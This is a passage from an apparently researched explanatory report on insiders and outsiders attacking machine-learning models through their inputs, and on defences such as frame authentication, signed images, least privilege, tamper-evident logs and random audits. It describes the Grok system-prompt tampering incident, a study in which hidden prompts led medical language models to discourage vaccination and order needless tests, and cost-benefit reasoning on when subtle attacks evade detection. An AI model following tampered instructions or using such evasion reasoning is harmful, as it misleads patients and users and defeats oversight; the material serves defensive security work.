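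Finlayson and colleagues suggest a simpler measure for medical images. The system could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, when the image is captured and store it securely. An investigator could later compare it with a hash of what the model received. Someone who can replace both the image and the stored hash can defeat this check, so a different person or organisation should hold the hashes.

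Neither measure stops a clinician who interferes before the camera records the image. In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera's lens. The fingerprint would match, since nobody altered the file. The patches in their tests reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, even when the attacker had only a stand-in model, while patches made from ordinary images left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. But the team added the patches digitally and didn't test them on a real lens.

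The 2018 paper also proposes that a third party process the raw images, so that neither the provider nor the insurer handles them before they reach the model. This removes both sides' write access instead of trying to detect its misuse. However, the third party's staff then need the same scrutiny, and the provider still controls what is in front of the camera.

Independent review can catch attacks that keys don't prevent, but the reviewer needs evidence that the insider doesn't control. A laboratory report on the removed mole is better evidence than a second look at the submitted photograph, which adds little if the change is invisible or the mole is borderline. Suppose the model reports cancer in 80 of a dermatologist's 100 cases and the laboratory confirms only 20 of those 80, while for other dermatologists the laboratory usually confirms 60 out of 80. No single case proves fraud, but the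 pattern gives the insurer a reason to investigate. The insurer would still have to inspect the images and equipment, because an honest dermatologist with an unusual camera might produce the same pattern.

### The nearest documented cases

In one exercise, Microsoft's own security testers combined a valid account with an evasion attack. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the case's ATLAS record, lists the steps. The team used the account to enter the network, then found and copied the model file and training data. It computed adversarial inputs offline with white-box methods and submitted them to the live model through an exposed programming interface.

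According to the *Case Studies Page*, the aim was to disrupt an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, and replaying the adversarial examples through the interface helped achieve it. AVID (2023) files the exercise under software vulnerability, information leak and adversarial example.

The team used the account to get a copy of the model and the interface to submit inputs. Better protection for the model file would have forced the team to develop its attack on a substitute model or by querying the real one. With the interface closed, the team would still have had a perfect copy of the model, but it would have needed another way to submit its adversarial inputs. The published summaries don't give a success rate or a perturbation budget, so they don't show how much the copied model improved the attack.

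Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what may be the same exercise. The team attacked a web portal for requesting computing resources, which used a model to decide which physical machine should handle each request. The team started with valid credentials because it assumed a real attacker could get them by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. The exercise therefore simulated an outsider with a stolen account rather than a disgruntled engineer, although both can have the same technical access.

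A change to xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 came closer to a real case of insider tampering. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. The change required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible but promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

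If s is the system prompt and u is the user's message, the model's input is the pair (s, u). Whoever changed s altered part of the input to every conversation that used it, without changing the model's weights. This is full write access to s. The new instructions were not an adversarial example, because they were in plain language and the model followed them. The attacker therefore needed neither gradients nor a stand-in model.

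xAI also said that the person had got around its existing review process for prompt changes. Review can stop an insider only if the live system refuses changes that nobody else has approved. A rule that staff should ask for approval leaves the decision with the person who wants to break it. The odd replies were also easy to notice, and users complained about them publicly, whereas a subtler instruction might have lasted longer.

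*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines a less conspicuous version in medicine, in which the attacker alters the hidden prompt that a third-party service adds to each user's query. The experiments used 1,200 patient notes to test whether the attack could make models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often, and recommend unnecessary scans and tests. Like the insurer in the earlier example, a doctor who used such a service would rely on an answer while someone else controlled part of the input.

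No malicious employee used an adversarial example against their employer's model in Microsoft's exercise, the Grok incident, or the attacks on Cylance and the Shanghai tax service described earlier. General statistics on insider incidents are a poor substitute for such examples because they often combine careless mistakes and stolen passwords with deliberate misuse, and thefts of customer records are of little use in judging the risk to a model's input. The lack of examples is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. As Draper told Federal News Network, "when the attackers do well, you don't know you're being attacked", and an organisation that finds only a wrong answer may assume the model made a mistake.

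## Whether an attacker with this access would use an adversarial example

Someone who can alter a model's input can often do harm in simpler ways than with an adversarial example. The administrator of the warehouse's recording server could compute a perturbation that hides a burglar from the detector, but could also replay last night's video of an empty aisle or delete the alarm after the detector raises it. If a simpler method works as well, the attacker has no reason to compute a perturbation, and the organisation gains little by paying for a model that withstands one.

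### Why an intruder might not bother

In RAND's study, Zhang and colleagues wrote that to deliver an attack digitally, an enemy would have to get into the US military's network and change the sensor data before the AI system processed it. An enemy with that access could also launch more destructive attacks, so the researchers assumed that the enemy could change only physical objects and signals. They used digital attacks in their experiments only as a best case for the attacker.

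Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) conclude in their university textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that digital attacks are probably a non-existent problem and that researchers should work on physical ones. They argue that a white-box attacker needs both the data stream and the exact model, and that anyone with both "might as well just change the prediction directly". They find the idea of a black-box attacker inside the system strange, because this attacker could reach the data stream but not the model's output. A customer who uses a public interface doesn't have to break in, but can only spoil the answers to their own queries, which Mucsányi and colleagues consider a poor goal.

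But an attacker can benefit from a wrong answer to their own query, as the spammer, the malware writer and the dermatologist in the earlier examples hope to. An attacker may also plausibly have access to the data but not the output, like the camera technician or someone in any organisation that gives its cameras, model and alarms to different teams. The objection is strongest against an intruder who controls the whole system.

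### How much freedom real attackers have

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible, and sorted attackers by what each is free to submit.

| Class | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed in ways no person could detect | None found |
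| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

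"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for example, don't mind odd cropping, so the uploader can alter the video visibly. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen input and can change it only slightly.

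The attacks in those papers also had simpler alternatives. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. If a traffic camera misreads an altered licence plate, the error leads only to a human review, but a retractable cover would hide the plate from the reviewer too. If a bank's software misreads an altered cheque, the bank will reverse the payment once a teller compares the image with the amount paid, so ordinary forgery may work better.

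An attacker may not need to alter the input. If a model mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs, someone who tries 20 of them at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Gilmer and colleagues call this search for existing errors the test set attack. A dishonest dermatologist with a copy of the insurer's classifier could pick out photos of harmless moles that it already labels cancerous and submit only those.

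A model that withstands small changes can also fail against crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was built to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1. They drew lines across digits at random angles and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. When they changed only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, the model misclassified every digit.

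Ian Goodfellow, one of the team, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought it matters for security whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors predictably, whereas an attacker who searches through ordinary photographs relies more on luck.

The team also accepted that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. It argued that attackers don't need a subtle attack, because they can use cruder methods instead. A subtle attack could still be the attacker's best choice in some cases.

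### How Raff and colleagues rate evasion attacks

Raff and colleagues rate an attack "realistic" if someone could carry it out with a reasonable expectation of success and a measurable effect, and "impractical" if the attacker would have to spend an unreasonable amount to get the necessary information. Their other two ratings, "solvable" and "unrealistic", apply mainly to model theft and poisoning. Their ratings for evasion depend on what the attacker knows.

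| Attacker's knowledge of the model | Likelihood of attack | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (black-box) | Low | Realistic |
| Some details (grey-box) | Medium | Realistic |
| Complete (white-box) | About zero | Impractical |

A black-box or grey-box attacker needs only an ordinary public interface and can often guess some of the model's details. Some argue that a white-box attacker probably has easier ways to do harm. Malware writers, for instance, can get past antivirus software with widely available "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents and require no machine learning.

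The ratings are the team's judgement about an average company, and the team notes that an attack it calls impractical may be a realistic concern for a particular company. The ratings also fit insiders poorly. In this scheme, a black-box attacker can alter data only before it reaches the system, which leaves out the camera technician. The white-box rating depends on how hard it is to get information about the model, but a data engineer can already open the model file. Only the argument about easier alternatives still applies to the engineer.

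Raff and colleagues take white-box attacks more seriously after a theft of data, and for products such as antivirus software that customers can take apart. They also see a higher risk for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way to attack it.

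### What attackers have done so far

Most of the evidence on real attackers points to simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

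This sample could miss the most successful attacks. It consists of pages near the detector's decision boundary, which experts had to review by hand. It would exclude any page that the detector confidently misclassified, and the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier showed that adversarial examples can cause such errors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the same 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues' presentation says only that the detector was uncertain about them.

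Attackers can substitute expertise for computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the work an attack takes. Researchers seldom measure that work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's time.

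Fooling the model may not be enough, because other defences often surround it. The same team describes Facebook's spam detection, where a spammer has to get past several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that, since attackers mostly use simple tactics, security practitioners have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

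Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks. The Shanghai tax fraud was the only one in which criminals evaded a model, and they did it with prepared video.

Newer sources add little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because a real attacker can't see the model's gradients or query it freely. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues, not a new count, for the lack of real cases. Two 2026 reports mentioned earlier, one on a toolkit for replacing a phone's camera feed and one on a break-in to steal data, don't involve perturbations.

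*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could use fuzzing, a form of random trial and error, instead of gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their presentation by saying that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

### When a subtle alteration is the best choice

Whether a subtle alteration is worth the extra effort depends on the checks the attacker has to get past.

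A person who also looks at the input may notice a crude change, but will also see whatever an adversarial example hides from the model. If a guard is watching the warehouse's video, a perturbation hides the burglar from the detector but not from the guard, while a replay of the empty aisle fools both. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a guarded checkpoint with face recognition, where a good prosthetic disguise is better than specially patterned glasses because it also fools the guard. An adversarial example is better than a crude change only when the person checks that the input looks genuine but cannot do the model's job. For instance, a clerk at the insurer may confirm that a photograph shows a mole without being able to tell whether it is cancerous.

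Sometimes nobody looks at the input. In RAND's scenario, analysts review the model's positive detections and only a small share of everything else. An enemy who could edit the video could crudely paint out the vehicle, and an analyst would probably never see the frame.

An attacker who cannot change the output, such as someone who can only upload a file, has to work through the input. An attacker who can change the output may have to do the same if an auditor reruns the model on the stored input. The rerun would expose an edited answer, but an adversarial input would normally produce the same wrong answer again. The rerun would also miss an attacker who replaced the input entirely, for example with a photograph of somebody else's mole.

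Some attackers control only one segment of the input path. The camera technician cannot delete alarms or edit the incident log, but can replay old video without knowing anything about the model. A perturbation becomes more useful if something would expose the replay, such as a second camera that shows a delivery van in an aisle that is empty in the replayed video.

If the organisation keeps the input as evidence, an investigator may examine it after the harm is done. A replayed recording would reveal tampering, while a slightly perturbed one may make the failure look like an ordinary model error, which gives an insider a better chance of avoiding suspicion. But the archived input contains the perturbation, and an investigator who finds another copy of the recording can compare the two.

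Repeating an attack makes small differences in detectability matter more. Suppose that a reviewer checks 1% of inputs at random and spots a crude alteration 90% of the time but a subtle one only 5% of the time. (These figures are invented.) An attacker who acts once will almost certainly escape notice with either method. Over 200 attacks, the chances of escaping notice every time are

crude: (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)²⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

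subtle: (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

A subtle attack can lose its value quickly once the defender notices it. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it is often trivial to update a model against a specific adversarial example. They estimated that developing countermeasures would take days to weeks and installing a software update would take hours. The time until someone notices the attack is much harder to predict, because it depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often spot checks are done.

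An adversarial example is most attractive when the attacker cannot change the output, a check would expose a replaced or replayed input, and nobody who could correct the model looks at the input in time. None of these conditions is enough alone. The dermatologist's situation would meet all three if the insurer checked whose mole was in the picture but left the diagnosis to the classifier.

### How to compare the alternatives

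The defender can make this comparison for each point of write access on the map of the input path:

1. Write down what the attacker wants to happen in the world, such as "no guard comes", rather than "the model makes an error".
2. List what else the same person could do to bring it about. They might replace, replay or delete the input, edit a record that people rely on, or change the model's output.
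3. For each method, estimate the effort, the chance that someone discovers it, and how fully it achieves the aim. Count any knowledge of the model as part of the effort.
4. Cross out the methods that existing checks already stop, and compare the rest with an adversarial example.
5. Block the attacker's best remaining method, then repeat the comparison, because the next-best method may now be an adversarial example.

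A simple formula shows how these estimates fit together. Let V be what the attacker gains from success, L what they lose if someone catches them, and c the cost of the attack. If s is the chance of success and d the chance of discovery, the attacker can expect to gain

sV − dL − c.

Write a for the adversarial example and b for the alternative. The adversarial example is the better choice when

V(sₐ − s_b) + L(d_b − dₐ) > cₐ − c_b.

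Suppose both methods succeed equally often, but the adversarial example takes an extra £3,000 of work and lowers the chance of discovery from 20% to 5%. The extra work pays off if L, the attacker's loss if discovered, is greater than £3,000 / 0.15 = £20,000. An employee who could lose a career or go to prison probably has more than that to lose, but a criminal group in a country that won't extradite its members may not. The employee may also have the model already, which reduces the extra work. Insiders therefore often have more reason than outsiders to choose a subtle attack, even though they have more alternatives.

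Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but they are still useful for ranking the methods and seeing which estimate would have to change to alter the ranking.

### A worked example in a radiology department

An attacker might want a hospital to miss a patient's lung tumour. In this example, a diagnostic program analyses the CT scan, a radiologist reads it, and the radiologist's report goes into the patient's medical record. The table compares the attacker's options.

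| Method | Effort | How someone might discover it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the scan | Low | Staff look for it | Delay until the hospital repeats the scan |
| Replace it with another patient's scan | Low | The anatomy differs from earlier scans | Misleads the program and the radiologist |
| Replay an older scan of the same patient | Low, if one exists | The two scans are identical | Misleads the program and the radiologist |
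| Remove the tumour from the image | High | The original turns up, or a new scan shows the tumour | Misleads the program and the radiologist |
| Make an adversarial example | High | The radiologist sees the tumour | Misleads only the program |
| Change the program's output | Low, with access to the results | Someone runs the program again | Misleads only people who rely on the program |
| Edit the report in the medical record | Low, with access to the records | The scan or the radiologist contradicts it | Misleads the doctors who treat the patient |

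An adversarial example is one of the worst options for this aim, because it takes a lot of work and leaves the tumour visible to the radiologist. Removing the tumour from the image is also difficult, but it is a better option because it can mislead the radiologist too, as the CT-scan experiment described earlier showed.

Raff and colleagues argue that altering a scan without detection takes considerably more effort than altering the medical record to achieve the same result. This is their judgement, not an experimental finding, and the comparison is slightly uneven because they require only the change to the scan to go unnoticed. An edited report could also be noticed, since it contradicts the scan and the radiologist may remember the original.

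The argument also assumes that the attacker can reach the record. A contractor who maintains the image archive may have no account on the records system. Even then, an adversarial example isn't the best choice, because the contractor could replay an older scan with much less work.

Most outside criminals would probably choose none of these methods. Raff and colleagues observe that attacks on hospitals mainly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. An adversarial attack currently offers criminals little benefit for a lot of effort.

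The comparison changes if the program decides which scans the radiologist reads first. A perturbed scan could then wait at the bottom of the queue for days. It would still show the patient's real tumour when the radiologist opened it, and the delay would look like the program's mistake. Deleting the scan would also cause a delay, but staff would notice it was missing. Replaying an older scan could cause a longer delay but would leave stronger evidence of tampering.

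Fraud gives an attacker a better reason to use an adversarial example. Suppose a private clinic earns money from follow-up scans, and an insurer approves them only if its own program finds a suspicious nodule in the first scan. Editing the clinic's records wouldn't help, because the insurer's program reads only the scan. The clinic also can't change the program's output. As with the dermatologist's photographs, submitting another patient's scan would work only until the insurer checked for it.

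After that, the clinic could add a false nodule to the image or perturb it. The false nodule is better for the clinic if a radiologist reviews each scan before the insurer approves the claim, because it may convince the radiologist as well as the insurer's program. If the review comes months later, the perturbed scan is safer, because the reviewer would see a healthy lung and might assume the program had raised a false alarm.

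The hospital should therefore protect its records and image archive before it pays for a more robust program. The insurer has more reason to test its program against perturbed scans, because it accepts images from people who profit from the program's errors.

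## Protecting the input path and catching tampering

The National Academies committee's first line of defence is to limit an attacker's access to the AI component, mostly through ordinary computer security. Its measures include network protection, checks on who may use which function, protection for stored and transmitted data, and robust sensors. The committee doesn't expect these to keep everyone out, and testers cannot try every possible break-in, so it also recommends several layers of defence and a zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every user, device and request, even those already inside the network. For a model's input, this means the computer running the model (the host) shouldn't accept a frame just because it arrived on the right cable.

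### How a sensor can authenticate its frames

The host needs proof that each frame came from the sensor and that nobody has changed it since. A message authentication code (MAC) provides this. It is a function that turns a secret key and any amount of data into a short string called a tag. We write k for the key, i for the frame's number and xᵢ for its pixel values.

1. The camera and the host agree on k when they start a session.
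2. For each frame, the camera adds 1 to its counter and computes tᵢ = MACₖ(i ‖ xᵢ), where ‖ means that the number and the pixels are joined end to end.
3. The camera sends i, xᵢ and tᵢ.
4. The host computes the tag again from the number and pixels it received. If the result differs from tᵢ, it rejects the frame.
5. The host also rejects the frame if i is not higher than the last number it accepted.
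6. The frame goes to the model only after it has passed both checks.

Suppose an attacker on the network raises one pixel value from 100 to 101. The altered frame needs a completely different tag, and without the key k the attacker can only guess it. A 128-bit tag has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a single guess succeeds with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A perturbation well inside any budget ε fails the check just as surely as a replaced picture, and a MAC has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow.

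The counter catches replayed frames. If the camera has reached frame 5,001 and the attacker sends frame 2,000 again, the tag is valid but the number is too low. If the attacker relabels the old frame as 5,001, the tag no longer matches. This works only if the camera never reuses a number with the same key, so it needs a new key whenever the counter restarts.

An attacker can still block frames or corrupt them so that the host discards them. For example, cutting the cable would hide a burglar if the host ignored the missing frames. The host therefore needs to raise an alarm if no valid frame arrives within a set time.

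### What a valid tag leaves open

A valid tag means that someone with the key tagged these exact values. Several attacks are compatible with that:

- Someone changes the scene, with a printed patch for example, and the camera faithfully tags the result.
- Someone alters the data before the camera computes the tag, by changing the camera's software or interfering with the signal inside it.
- Someone alters the data after the host has checked it, for instance in a shared folder of decoded frames.
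- An insider gets hold of the key and tags whatever they like.
- The person who lawfully submits the input is the attacker, like the dermatologist in the earlier example.

A MAC is more exposed to insiders than a digital signature because the host holds a copy of the key k, so an administrator who can read the host's memory may be able to forge frames. A camera that uses signatures keeps the private key to itself, and the host checks frames with a public key that cannot create signatures. Signatures take more computing, so systems commonly use them once to prove the camera's identity and then agree on a shared key for the video.

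The host should also do its own resizing and decoding after the check. Resizing changes the pixel values, which invalidates the tag, so a system that resizes frames on another machine has to check them there first and then protect the resized frames again.

### Authentication in vehicle cameras

The car industry has a detailed public framework for this kind of protection. Many image sensors, in phones as well as cars, send their data to a processor over a connection called CSI-2. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, has added security specifications, described in its *MIPI Camera Security Framework*. The components authenticate each other and set up a secure session, and the sensor then adds authentication codes to its data. Encryption is optional. The protection runs from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so nobody has to trust the bridges in between. Protecting each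 link separately would expose the data inside every bridge that removed and reapplied the protection.

The specification for image data is version 2.0 of Camera Service Extensions, from April 2024. The functional-safety features listed in MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* include a frame counter, which detects frames that are accidentally lost or duplicated, and a cyclic redundancy check, which detects transmission errors. Neither stops an attacker by itself, because anyone who changes a frame can recalculate the redundancy check, which uses no secret, and can write a new number into a counter that the tag doesn't cover. MIPI also states that the sender applies security before the safety features, so a buyer should ask whether some authenticated number protects against replay. In *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026), the chip-design company Synopsys claims that its version of the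 standard does protect against replay.

Manufacturers can also choose how much of each frame to protect. MIPI's options range from authenticating and encrypting the whole frame, through authenticating only part of it, to no protection, and the setting can change from one frame to the next. *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2025), written by two Qualcomm engineers who lead MIPI's security group, attributes this flexibility to the huge volume of sensor data and the tight limits on power and heat. An 8-megapixel sensor running at 60 frames per second, with 12 bits per pixel, produces about 5.8 billion bits every second. The standard's encryption algorithm, AES, works on 128-bit blocks, so a full check means processing 45 million blocks a second for one camera.

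Partial protection may be reasonable against a fault or a crude substitution, but it is a poor defence against adversarial examples. In the earlier linear example, an attacker who could change every value by 4/255 moved the score by 23.6. If the tag covers half the values and the weights are spread evenly, the attacker can still move the score by 11.8, which is enough to raise it from −10 to above zero.

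Commands sent to the camera need protection too. An attacker who can change the exposure or switch on a test pattern can alter the picture before the sensor tags it. According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, the alliance released a specification for this control channel in December 2025 and planned further updates for 2026 to shorten the time between switching on a camera and receiving secure video. Only members can read the full specifications, which limits outside scrutiny.

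Some protected sensors are already on sale. The chip maker onsemi says in Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors* that it began adding security features to its image sensors in 2018 at the request of early customers. The article gives the example of a replay attack, in which the car's processor receives looped pictures of a clear road. Sony offers camera verification and tamper detection as options on an automotive sensor, according to OPLI's *IMX828 CMOS image sensor for automotive cameras with built-in MIPI A-PHY interface*. Sensors that follow the new MIPI standard are at an earlier stage. OmniVision planned to send out samples of one in November 2025 and start mass production in the last quarter of 2026. Carmakers can therefore buy the technology, but these announcements don't show how many cars use it or which level of protection is switched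 on.

### Signed photographs and medical scans

More people handle photographs and scans than handle a car's video, so it helps to attach proof of integrity to the file. C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, does this for photographs. The camera computes a hash of the picture, puts it in a record with details such as the time and device, and signs the record. Editing software can add signed records of later changes. Anyone can check whether the pixels still match the signed hash.

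Leica sold a camera with C2PA in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photographs since 2025. C2PA was designed to inform people who look at pictures rather than to protect a model, and anyone can strip the record from a file. An insurer that relied on it would have to refuse every photograph without a valid record. It would also need to check when each photograph was taken or ask for a new one, because a genuine signature on an old photograph stays valid.

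An attacker can intervene before the camera signs an image. In 2025, soon after Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera, a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed file from a picture that the camera had not originally signed. The cryptography worked correctly, but the camera signed an image it should not have. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

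DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has included digital signatures for many years. A scanner can sign the pixel data and chosen parts of the header, such as the patient's identity. If it signed everything, any legitimate correction to the header, such as fixing a misspelt name, would invalidate the signature. Compressing the image again can also invalidate it.

Hospitals seem to use these signatures rarely. Mirsky and colleagues, who altered lung scans on a hospital network in the experiment described earlier, recommended them in 2019 but had not seen an image archive that used them. A signature helps only if the diagnostic program checks it and rejects unsigned scans, and rejecting them is difficult while some of a hospital's scanners cannot sign.

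### Countermeasures to camera injection

An identity check on a customer's phone is harder to protect because the attacker may own the sensor. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) include rules for this case. They apply to services that confirm people's identities remotely, including those that US federal agencies run or buy. The table lists four of the rules, with an assessment of how well each works when the attacker controls the phone.

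| Measure | Status | Against someone who controls the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Use technical controls, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones | Required | Helps unless the attacker's tools hide the signs |
| Analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery | Required | Helps if the forgery leaves traces that the software recognises |
| Use an authenticated, protected channel to the server | Required | Little help, because the fake enters before the channel starts |
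| Authenticate the sensor, or have the device attest to its own state | Recommended | Helps if the attacker cannot forge the proof |

The measure closest to sensor authentication is only a recommendation, probably because many people's webcams and older phones cannot support it. Tools like the Android toolkit described earlier can also fake attestation.

NIST also requires liveness checks when a service collects and compares faces remotely. These make injection harder because the attacker must both insert a video and make it pass as a live person. NIST warns that even this combination doesn't cover every attack. Services must test their forgery detectors on real and manipulated media and record how many forgeries get through. Those tests use the attacks available to the tester. An attacker who films their own face and perturbs the video slightly may leave none of the traces of a face swap.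 The forgery detector may also be a model that adversarial examples can fool.

For live video interviews, staff must look for signs of tampering, such as delays and mismatched sound, and must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face. The interview software may not warn them. The US Department of Homeland Security said in 2024 that Teams, Zoom and Webex let a caller substitute a virtual camera without notifying the other participants. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks seeks solution to secure live video streams* reports that the department, which holds some immigration interviews online, was looking for a fix.

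Europe has a common method for testing products against injection. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, explains how to plan a test of an injection detector. CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years. After two years, CEN's members review whether it should become a full European standard. The specification does not cover cryptographic mechanisms, so passing the test is no evidence that the sensor's keys are safe. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* proposed an international counterpart.

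Companies already advertise results under the CEN specification. In *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, iProov claims that it passed at the "High" level and blocked every attempt in 40 days of independent testing, while wrongly rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. A perfect score is easier to interpret when the number of attempts is known. If a laboratory made 300 independent attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate of those attacks could still be about 1%, and attacks the laboratory didn't try could succeed more often.

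### Limiting what each insider can do

Identity standards focus on the applicant and leave other rules to cover the service's own staff. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* classifies insider threats as attacks on infrastructure, to be handled by traditional controls such as intrusion protection, record keeping and independent audits.

Least privilege is the most basic of these controls. Each account gets only the access its job requires, and only for as long as necessary. In the warehouse example, the camera technician needs to adjust the camera but doesn't need to write to the recording server. A support contractor can usually work on a test copy, with a temporary account for the rare repair that needs the live system. Only the program that decodes the video should be able to write to the folder of decoded frames. The map of the input path lists who can change the data at each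 stage, so the organisation can use it to remove access from anyone who doesn't currently need it.

Software, like people, needs checks and limits on its access. Smith and Ingram advise organisations to verify pre-trained models with cryptographic checksums or digital signatures and to test them in isolation before use. The same precautions suit preprocessing code. Smith and Ingram also recommend limiting automation for AI agents. For example, an agent that only summarises patient records can use an account that cannot edit them.

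Separation of duties, discussed earlier, should cover software updates and keys as well as data. The person who writes a preprocessing update shouldn't be able to release it alone, and whoever maintains the camera shouldn't control its signing key. Organisations can keep such keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key, and require two people to change its settings. The module still signs whatever an authorised program sends it, so organisations also need to control which programs are authorised to use it.

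Small organisations may not have enough staff to separate every duty, but they can at least keep the logs out of the administrator's reach. For example, the host can record a hash of every input just before the model processes it and immediately send the record to a system that another team or company runs. An administrator who swaps a video and later restores the original then can't hide the swap, because the restored video won't match the recorded hash.

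The log can also protect itself. Write H for a hash function and eⱼ for the j-th entry, and let each entry's hash include the one before it:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ).

If someone edits entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every hash after it change. The administrator could recompute the whole chain to hide the edit, but the new h₁₀₀₀ would not match a copy that an outsider already holds. Sending the latest hash to an outside party every hour therefore makes later edits to earlier entries detectable, without sharing the pictures. These edits are caught only if someone compares the records, and the comparison cannot detect an input that was falsified before the host recorded it.

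### Comparing several sensors

A second source of data can expose a false input even when every tag is valid. If the warehouse has two cameras and a motion sensor, an attacker must alter all three feeds consistently to hide a burglar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that combining different sensor types, sampling rates and image resolutions can further reduce the risk from adversarial attacks. Their military scenario used ordinary cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals.

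The benefit depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose three sensors each feed a separate detector, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of taking control of each sensor's data. Any sensor the attacker doesn't control works perfectly.

| The system reports an object when | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of faking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
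| At least two sensors detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three detect it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The first rule makes hiding very difficult but lets an attacker cause a false alarm through any one sensor. A security guard may accept that, but a driver whose car brakes suddenly for an imaginary obstacle may not. The system can also report disagreement between sensors as a possible attack, but fog or a dirty lens can also make sensors disagree, so staff will have to deal with false alarms.

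These figures assume the attacker must break into each stream separately. If all three streams pass through one recording server, its administrator can change them together. If the only threat is a 10% chance that this administrator is dishonest, every figure in the table becomes 10%, whichever rule the system uses. The same problem arises if one password opens every camera or one contractor maintains them all. Separate keys, networks and administrators restore some of the advantage, but they cost more, and an insider where the streams meet can still get around them. Each stream needs authentication up to that point, and the program that combines them needs its own protection.

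Feeding all the sensor streams into a single neural network is a weaker check than running a separate detector on each stream and comparing the results. In a linear model that adds up evidence from every sensor, altered camera pixels can shift the total enough to outweigh correct evidence from the radar. Separate detectors let the system notice that the camera and the radar disagree.

### How much a random audit catches

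Audits are meant to catch tampering that the other controls missed. In a random audit, staff check a random sample of the model's decisions against inputs from an independent source, such as a second camera, a fresh photograph or the scanner's own copy of a scan. Rerunning the model on the stored file would miss an adversarial example.

If an audit examines each decision with probability p, and an insider has attacked n of them, the chance of examining at least one attacked decision is

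1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, the results are:

| Attacked decisions | Chance of examining at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

An insurer that checks 1% of claims will probably examine at least one false claim from a dermatologist who cheats hundreds of times, but it will probably miss an employee who needs only ten false decisions. To have a 95% chance of examining at least one of those ten, the insurer would have to check about 26% of all decisions.

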